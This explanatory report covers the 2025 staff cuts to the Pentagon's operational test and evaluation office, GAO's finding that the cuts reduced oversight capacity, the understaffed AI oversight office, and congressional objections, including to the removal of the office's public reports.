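The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of the Pentagon's major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 as an independent check, and the office wrote the 2024 manual on AI. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law. The order cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year and help the department field weapons faster.

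*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system, also contributed to the cuts.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors they had to cover more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

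The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole decline, because the department had cancelled or merged some of the programs. Even so, there were nearly six programs for each civilian post after the cuts, compared with about two before. The office has since regained some posts. GAO lists 45 for January 2026, or about four programs per post, but its breakdown may be incomplete because it shows only 89 posts before the cuts.

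Weapons in the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" of acquisition may receive especially little scrutiny. In February 2026, the testing office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Some of the testing office's staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

The audit doesn't identify any weapon that reached troops with a flaw because of the cuts, and much of its evidence comes from staff affected by the cuts. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the armed services still run their own operational tests. But with fewer people to document problems, the lack of a known case isn't very reassuring.

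The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, having filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Congress responded to the cuts with a law requiring the department to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department was not complying, and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reported the removal. The office's public findings have sometimes contradicted more favourable accounts, as with the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft.
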